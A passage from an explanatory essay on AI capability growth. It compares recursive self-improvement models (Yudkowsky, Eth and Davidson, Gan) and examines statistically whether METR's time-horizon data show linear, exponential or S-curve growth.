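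In the Chicago reactor, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, but it is about 1,200 times as fast in the second because each generation follows the last much sooner.

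Yudkowsky uses the reactor's three regimes to sort opinions about AI, though he warns against treating the reactor as evidence. Someone who expects returns well below 1 predicts an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, an amount of work w yields an improvement of log(w), reinvesting that improvement yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting with w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the returns are 6.908, then 6.915, and they barely change after that. Someone who expects returns slightly above 1 predicts that AI will grow much as the world economy has, roughly exponentially. Someone who expects returns far above 1 predicts an explosion, because an AI can improve its own hardware and algorithms in ways that people can't improve their brains.

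The fizzle argument adds work to improvement, but the two have no obvious common unit, unlike the neutrons that enter and leave a nuclear reaction. If each unit of improvement were worth 1,000 units of work, the first reinvestment would raise the return by 30% instead of 0.1%. The process would still level off, but at a noticeably higher point.

### Counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence

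Economists' models often avoid these difficulties by measuring something other than intelligence. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research, and assumes that the amount of hardware stays fixed. In its toy model, every AI researcher writes one paper a month and never gets better at it. Once the AIs have written enough papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

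The table shows two versions. Each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the previous doubling in one version, and one and a half times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

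Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows in the first and speeds up in the second, which reaches a singularity after eight months. Growth is exponential in the case between them, where the number of papers doubles and every wait stays at two months. Eth and Davidson admit that progress seems very unlikely to match this case exactly. They suggest that governments might keep growth near exponential by imposing restrictions when progress accelerates and relaxing them when it slows.

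Their general model uses the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. They call this number r, but it isn't the exponent in kA^r, so we call it s. Efficiency is then proportional to R^s, which is Roth's model with f(x) = x^s and efficiency in place of intelligence. The exponent in the growth law is 2 − 1/s.

For image recognition, the research group Epoch estimated s at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After considering other fields and improvements in capability, Eth and Davidson put s for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lower this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments. Their best estimate therefore covers nearly every growth law in this debate, from linear growth in efficiency at s = 0.5 (an exponent of 0) to a singularity at s = 2 (an exponent of 1.5).

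Software could still improve quickly for a while if s is below 1. If its efficiency first doubles in a month and s is 0.7, the next four doublings take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes the software roughly 30 times as efficient in under a year. If s is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how a standard economic model leads to similar results. In that model, the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers L and on existing technology A:

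dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, L is proportional to A, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, growth leads to a singularity even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

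The paper objects that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, when A is computational efficiency. In the toy model, the number of researchers grows towards infinity while each one's ability is assumed to stay constant. The paper still treats such models as a rough lower bound, since an AI that could multiply its labour could also choose to make itself more intelligent.

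Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson do allow for improvements in capability. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. But an equivalent gain in efficiency may not always exist. For example, if a stronger system can find a proof that no number of copies of a weaker system could find, running more copies can't match the improvement.

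### The time it takes to go round the loop

All the differential equations above assume that every tiny improvement contributes to the next one immediately. But AI developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help develop its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each cycle of this process takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

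When r = 2, a quantity that rises from 100 to 110 in the first year follows the hyperbola 1,100/(11 − t) if feedback is continuous. If it instead improves once a year, adding A²/1,000 each time, it also reaches 110 after the first year, but its later values are different.

| Year | Continuous feedback | Yearly loops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 183 | 180 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 613 |
| 11 | infinite | 989 |
| 13 | – | 5,830 |
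| 15 | – | about 1.6 million |

By year 20, the number in the last column has more than 100 digits. This growth is superexponential, but the number stays finite in every year because finitely many loops can add only a finite amount. The same holds for any fixed generation time and any finite improvement per loop.

When loops vary in length, a singularity requires both that they shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period and that their gains add up without limit. If the loops last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. If they last 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year, ⅛ year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and a fixed gain of one point per loop is enough for a singularity.

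Training time can approach zero without producing a singularity. Eth and Davidson point out that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a thirtyfold gain could make a two-month run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a larger system. They argue that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, training time could approach zero and progress could become extremely fast. Runs of 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ months, and so on, would fit that description without producing a singularity, and 1,000 of them would take only about 15 months.

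Training runs probably can't become arbitrarily short. The paper describes what might happen if each loop multiplies capability by a constant factor and the generation time falls to some minimum. Growth is exponential while people do the research, superexponential while AI shortens the loops, and exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the loops reach their minimum length. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and the curve becomes logistic.

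Human work can set such a minimum. Another reader of Roth's post noted that if people must do a tenth of the research, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process only tenfold. If people must do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold. The pace could therefore rise very sharply as AI takes over the last human tasks, whatever the returns to research. Sceptics reply that the last tenth of the work is often the hardest to automate.

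Unlike r, the generation time (how long one loop takes) doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. The paper suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. But when loops have a fixed length, whether growth is exponential or linear still depends on the choice between a measure and its logarithm.

### An index tied to research speed

A modeller can remove that freedom by defining the measure through its effect on research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper on international agreements to pause AI development, uses a capability index F that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates machine learning engineering. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The growth law is

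dF/dt = θ·10^F·√(research compute)

where θ is a constant. For the same compute, research is therefore ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Together, better AI and more compute make the index rise about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The whole journey takes 18 months, but the first half of the index takes about 15 of them and the second half only about 3.

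The factor 10^F gives Gan's numbers a meaning because each equal step on the index multiplies research speed by the same amount. Each tenth of the index raises that speed by about 26%, and at the halfway point research on the same compute runs about 3.2 times as fast as at the start. Without this factor, the statement that the second half takes three months would mean very little, because an index with fixed ends can have its middle anywhere. For example, the share of the 18 months that has passed would also be a valid index, and progress on it would be linear.

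| Month | Gan's index | Research speed on the same compute | Share of the time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 3.1 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| 18 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The same events could also be measured with the index in the last column, and the dates in the first column would not change. Research speed would then grow by a factor of 1.5 over the first half of the index and by a factor of 6.6 over the second half.

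Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes the tenfold speed-up, so the figures of 15 and 3 months follow from those inputs rather than from data. A different speed-up would move the halfway point. With no speed-up, growth in compute alone would bring the index to 0.5 after about 11.2 of the 18 months.

Because the index is the logarithm of research speed, it makes the assumed feedback look weaker than it is. If G is the speed in the third column, then G grows at a rate proportional to G² at any given level of compute. The exponent is the same as in Alexander's example, where each breakthrough also makes research faster by a fixed percentage. Gan's model stops at 1, but if the same law continued, both the speed and the index would become infinite in month 19.2, little more than a month later.

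## Testing whether data show a line or an exponential

Once people agree on a measure, they can use statistics to test whether it grows linearly or exponentially. Suppose its yearly values are 100, 190, 410 and 790.

1. Fit both models. The usual method, least squares, looks for the smallest total of squared errors. The best straight line is 29 + 229t, and 100·2^t is a good exponential.
2. Compare the errors. The squared errors add up to about 21,070 for the line and 300 for the exponential.
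3. Look at the residuals, which are the data minus the predictions. The line leaves +71, −68, −77 and +74, so it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Data that curve upwards leave this pattern. The exponential leaves 0, −10, +10 and −10, with no clear bend.
4. Penalise extra parameters. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through any four points, so its perfect fit means nothing. For less extreme cases, statisticians often use the Akaike criterion, n·ln(mean squared error) + 2k, where n is the number of data points and k the number of parameters. The lowest value wins.
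5. Predict new data. For the fifth year, the line predicts 945, the cubic 1,360 and the exponential 1,600. A fifth value of 1,590 would be strong evidence for the exponential.

The data used to test a model have to be independent of the data used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Many of the tasks are variants of one another, so they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and tested each statistical model on families they had not used to fit it. Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than independent attempts would. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at the same task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

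### Why a short series can't decide

An exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its ends. The table shows the largest gap between them, as a percentage of the exponential's value. The last column gives the number of independent measurements needed, where the gap is widest, to tell the two apart with about 95% confidence. These numbers apply if we know the two ends exactly and each measurement between them could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

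| Doublings covered | Largest gap | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | about 135 |
| 2 | 26% | 9 |
| 3 | 67% | 2 |

Waiting for two more doublings is therefore far more useful than measuring the first one more often.

A factor of two is a realistic error for time horizons. METR (2026) reports that its error bars have historically been a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods, such as the 15 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

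Many of METR's errors affect all models in the same way. If its tasks are easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* therefore reports more confidence in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

### Minutes or logarithms

Suppose a curve predicts 150 minutes for a model with a horizon of 300 minutes, and 2 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes. Both predictions are half the true value, so the errors are equal in logarithms. Squared in minutes, the errors are 22,500 and 4. A curve fitted by minimising squared error in minutes will therefore follow the longest horizons closely, and the short ones will barely affect it.

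Whether to measure horizons in minutes or in logarithms depends on the type of measurement error. METR's horizons are uncertain by a multiplicative factor, which favours logarithms. Minutes would be the natural scale if every horizon were uncertain by a fixed amount, such as ten minutes.

### METR's exponential

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The fit gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, and explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. The paper reports that linear and hyperbolic growth both fit the data poorly.

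A rough calculation shows why. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. We can draw a line, an exponential and the simple hyperbola C/(T − t) through those two points and compare the horizons they predict for the models in between.

| Model | Line | Exponential | Hyperbola | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 84 min | 17 min | 9 sec | 9 min |
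| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 95 min | 37 min | 15 sec | 18 min |
| o1 (December 2024) | 104 min | 68 min | 34 sec | 39 min |

The line is up to ten times too high. The hyperbola is at least 60 times too low and would have reached infinity within a day of o3's release. The exponential is much closer, though too high by about a factor of two for all three models. The data range from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, which is nearly 12 doublings and easily enough to rule out a straight line when the values are measured in minutes.

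The data are much less able to rule out more flexible curves. METR didn't fit any in its paper because it expected extra parameters to cause overfitting with only 12 models. Candidates included a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, and a logistic curve. A logistic curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still has 90% of its initial relative growth rate, so a doubling time of 207 days would have lengthened only to 230, which is within METR's confidence interval.

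Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating shapes to the task results and found that all four fit equally well. The "linear" shape is a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, which means exponential growth when the horizon is measured in minutes. The forecasts differ, with a 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years of June 2031 to October 2033 for the linear shape and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic one. METR's data therefore support exponential growth over linear growth in minutes, but don't show whether the growth is exactly exponential.

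### An S-curve that turned in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged the exponential model more directly in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, by minimising squared errors in minutes. On the fitted curve, growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down on June 6, 2025. They note that models since September 2024 lie on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

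The S-curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The S-curve has three parameters and the exponential has two, but the S-curve would still score much better on the Akaike criterion, by about 56 to 91 points.

That comparison is unfair to the exponential, because METR chose its curve to minimise errors in logarithms and Ge and colleagues scored it in minutes. The same problem affects another curve they fitted, a product of two exponential components. This curve includes the simple exponential as a special case, so it can't do worse than the simple exponential on the criterion used to fit it. Its mean squared error is nevertheless higher, at 2,875, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' successes and failures on tasks, not to the horizons in minutes.

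Scoring in minutes also hides large errors for early models. If an S-curve has the same turning point and a ceiling of four hours, and passes through o1's horizon of 39 minutes, it implies a horizon of about 10 seconds for the original GPT-4. That model's horizon on METR's old tasks was about five minutes, so the curve's value is too low by a factor of about 30, but this error adds less than 2 to the mean squared error.

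The straight middle section is also weaker evidence than it looks. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 137 minutes for GPT-5, which is less than two doublings. An exponential through those two points differs from the straight line between them by at most 21%.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it, and their models have more parameters than METR's. They also call the comparison of errors unfair because the fitting methods differ. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. The version for a machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

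### The ceiling and the models that followed

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but we can work out a limit for it:

1. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point.
2. A mean squared error of 27 over 15 models is a total of about 411, so the curve misses no single model by more than about 20 minutes.
3. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was below 157 minutes by then, and lower still in June.
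4. The ceiling is therefore below 314 minutes, or 5.2 hours. With typical errors of 5 minutes, it is probably about four hours or slightly less.

METR's later estimates use a different set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer. If we raise the ceiling by the same percentage, it is probably about six hours and at most about eight. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which is above the ceiling, but the confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, so this result isn't decisive. METR then put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least twice the highest ceiling. Unless the newer tasks inflate these models' horizons far more than GPT-5's, progress has gone well past the level where the S-curve should have flattened.

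The same paper has a second model that is harder to refute. It splits capability into a base component, which comes from larger models and more training data, and a reasoning component, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and each component follows its own S-curve. The fitted turning points are November 21, 2024 for the base component and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this view, growth can keep looking exponential as long as each new technology arrives before the last one levels off.

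Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model, a product of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last turning point. In between, its relative growth rate falls as one component after another stops contributing, so the theorem can't explain a speed-up. The fitted model can, because its reasoning component adds a new source of growth in 2024.

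This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling GPT-5's 137 minutes every seven months gives nearly seven hours by that date. The base component would have levelled off by then and the reasoning component would be just over halfway to its ceiling, so the horizon could at most roughly double again, to about 14 hours on the old tasks or 21 on the newer ones. Faisal's report of GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a working week would put it at nearly twice the 21-hour ceiling. That figure is rough, so this is weaker evidence than the failure of the simple S-curve.

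A critic can always fit another S-curve with a later turning point and a higher ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, as case counts do in an epidemic. It mocks people who respond to any rising trend by drawing a curve that flattens just before the level under discussion. The criticism is fair when no evidence supports the flattening. Ge and colleagues at least gave a date and a mechanism, so later models can count against their prediction.

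### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The frontier's slope on the Epoch Capabilities Index became steeper in 2024, and METR's time horizon began doubling faster. The index behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steeper line on the index corresponds to faster exponential growth in the horizon. At 5 index points per doubling, a rise from 8 to 15 points a year corresponds to a drop in doubling time from 7.5 months to 4. Growth after a single change of slope is still exponential, and would be superexponential only if the rate kept rising.

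Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth is linear or exponential. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* calculates that going from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. At one doubling every 131 days, it takes 2.9 years. If the horizon instead kept gaining the same number of minutes per day as it did between o1 and GPT-5, reaching a working month would take about 68 years.

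The paper already raised the possibility of a speed-up. It found o3 above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006, so a gap that large would be unlikely if o3 had followed the trend. An early analysis of models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. But the paper expressed little confidence in a trend based on so few models, and it left a formal test for a change of slope to future work. Such a test has to account for how the date of the change is chosen, because trying every possible date and reporting the best one makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

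METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These estimates came before the correction that lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, but a 20% cut removes only about a third of a doubling, which is too little to explain the difference between these doubling times.

The best test is to fit a trend up to a given date and check it against later models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, proposes such a test using only models released before coding agents changed the market. It cautions that passing it would not validate the path after that. We can do a simple version with METR's newer tasks by drawing a line and an exponential through GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

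| Model | Line's forecast | Exponential's forecast | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 73 min | 115 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 82 min | 178 min | 293 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 87 min | 238 min | 719 min |

The exponential does better than the line for all three models, but both are too low. A line fitted only to recent models would be steeper and do better. Still, an exponential with a constant doubling time of 174 days fits the first two models exactly but clearly underestimates the later ones.

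Epoch AI ran a more careful test on four measures. It fitted several curves to each, including a simple linear trend and a hyperbolic one, and compared how well they predicted data not used in the fitting. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. The fourth measure, the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration.

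### Could the tests explain the speed-up?

When two measures speed up together, each seems to confirm the other. A sceptic can still argue that both measures changed their mix of tests at about the time reasoning models arrived, and that the new tests make the same progress look larger.

METR's original task set combined very short tasks, which take people less than a minute, with longer ones that might require many steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task and by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, on a task with ten independent steps. Longer tasks may therefore show larger differences between models, but METR fits each model with a single slope for short and long tasks.

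METR's data give this some support. If we change the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter, even though a better model should not get a shorter horizon. This happens because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% earlier. Excluding the shortest tasks also reduces the doubling time for models from 2023 to 2025 from 207 days to 172, although the METR paper says this difference is within the margin of error.

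The Epoch index has a similar problem. Many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and their fitted slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. They are about twice as steep without Epoch's adjustment, which pulls the slopes towards a common value. If the unadjusted slopes are right, the index overstates recent gains by about a third compared with earlier ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation.

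The join between short and long tasks probably doesn't explain all of METR's speed-up, because progress also sped up within the main set of longer tasks. GPT-4 already succeeded on 98% of the shortest tasks in March 2023. On the longer tasks, the frontier success rate rose 7 percentage points in 14 months, from 23% for GPT-4 to 30% for GPT-4o in May 2024, and then 35 points in the next 11 months, to 65% for o3 in April 2025. The longer tasks may still have suited reasoning models especially well. Whether that distorts the result depends on what people want to measure. If the most valuable work also requires long chains of reasoning, faster progress on these tasks may accurately reflect progress on that work.

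Errors in task lengths can change the slope too. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. But the benchmark's annotators had estimated times for an engineer who already knew the code. Four problems they had put at under 15 minutes, which METR counted as 3.9 minutes, took METR's contractors about 33 minutes on average. If the times for easy tasks are too low, early models get horizons that are too short, and later growth looks too fast.

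Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for the AI systems. A system whose ability rises steadily would therefore pass through that range quickly and then seem to slow down. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Statistical models that allowed for this predicted unseen results better than the usual straight-line relationship on all 12 scores. The estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the GPT-4 period.

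However, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's exponential trend. They point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the trend comes from the data. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time, and found that on a suitable scale these abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian's method assumes that all tasks separate systems equally sharply, so it can't test the sceptic's explanation of the speed-up.

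### Linear growth in productivity

Economists face a similar choice with productivity, meaning how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Standard models assume that it grows by a constant percentage each year, but Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that it grows by a constant amount. He fits both models to historical data for the United States and other countries, and finds that the linear model forecasts better. He concludes that new ideas add to productivity instead of multiplying it. Over the very long run, he allows for a few breaks after which the yearly gain is larger.

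Productivity grows so slowly that even a long record may be too short to distinguish a line from an exponential. At 1% a year, 70 years of data cover only one doubling. The growth rate gives a clearer test, because under linear growth it must halve by the time productivity doubles. But exponential growth could also slow for some other reason, such as less spending on research.

A linear model with enough breaks, each making the line steeper, can follow an exponential as closely as anyone likes. A fair comparison therefore has to count the date and size of every break as extra parameters, or test the linear model on years after the last break.

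Philippon's result also depends on where productivity enters the formula for output. A common version is

output = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. An economist can describe the same output by supposing that technology makes each worker more effective:

output = K^(1/3) · (B·L)^(2/3)

The two formulas agree if B = A^1.5. If A grows linearly through 1, 2, 3 and 4, B grows by a larger amount each time, through 1, 2.8, 5.2 and 8. If A grows exponentially, B does too, at 1.5 times A's relative rate. Data on output, capital and labour can't show whether A or B is the right measure of productivity, so "productivity grows linearly" is a claim about A alone.
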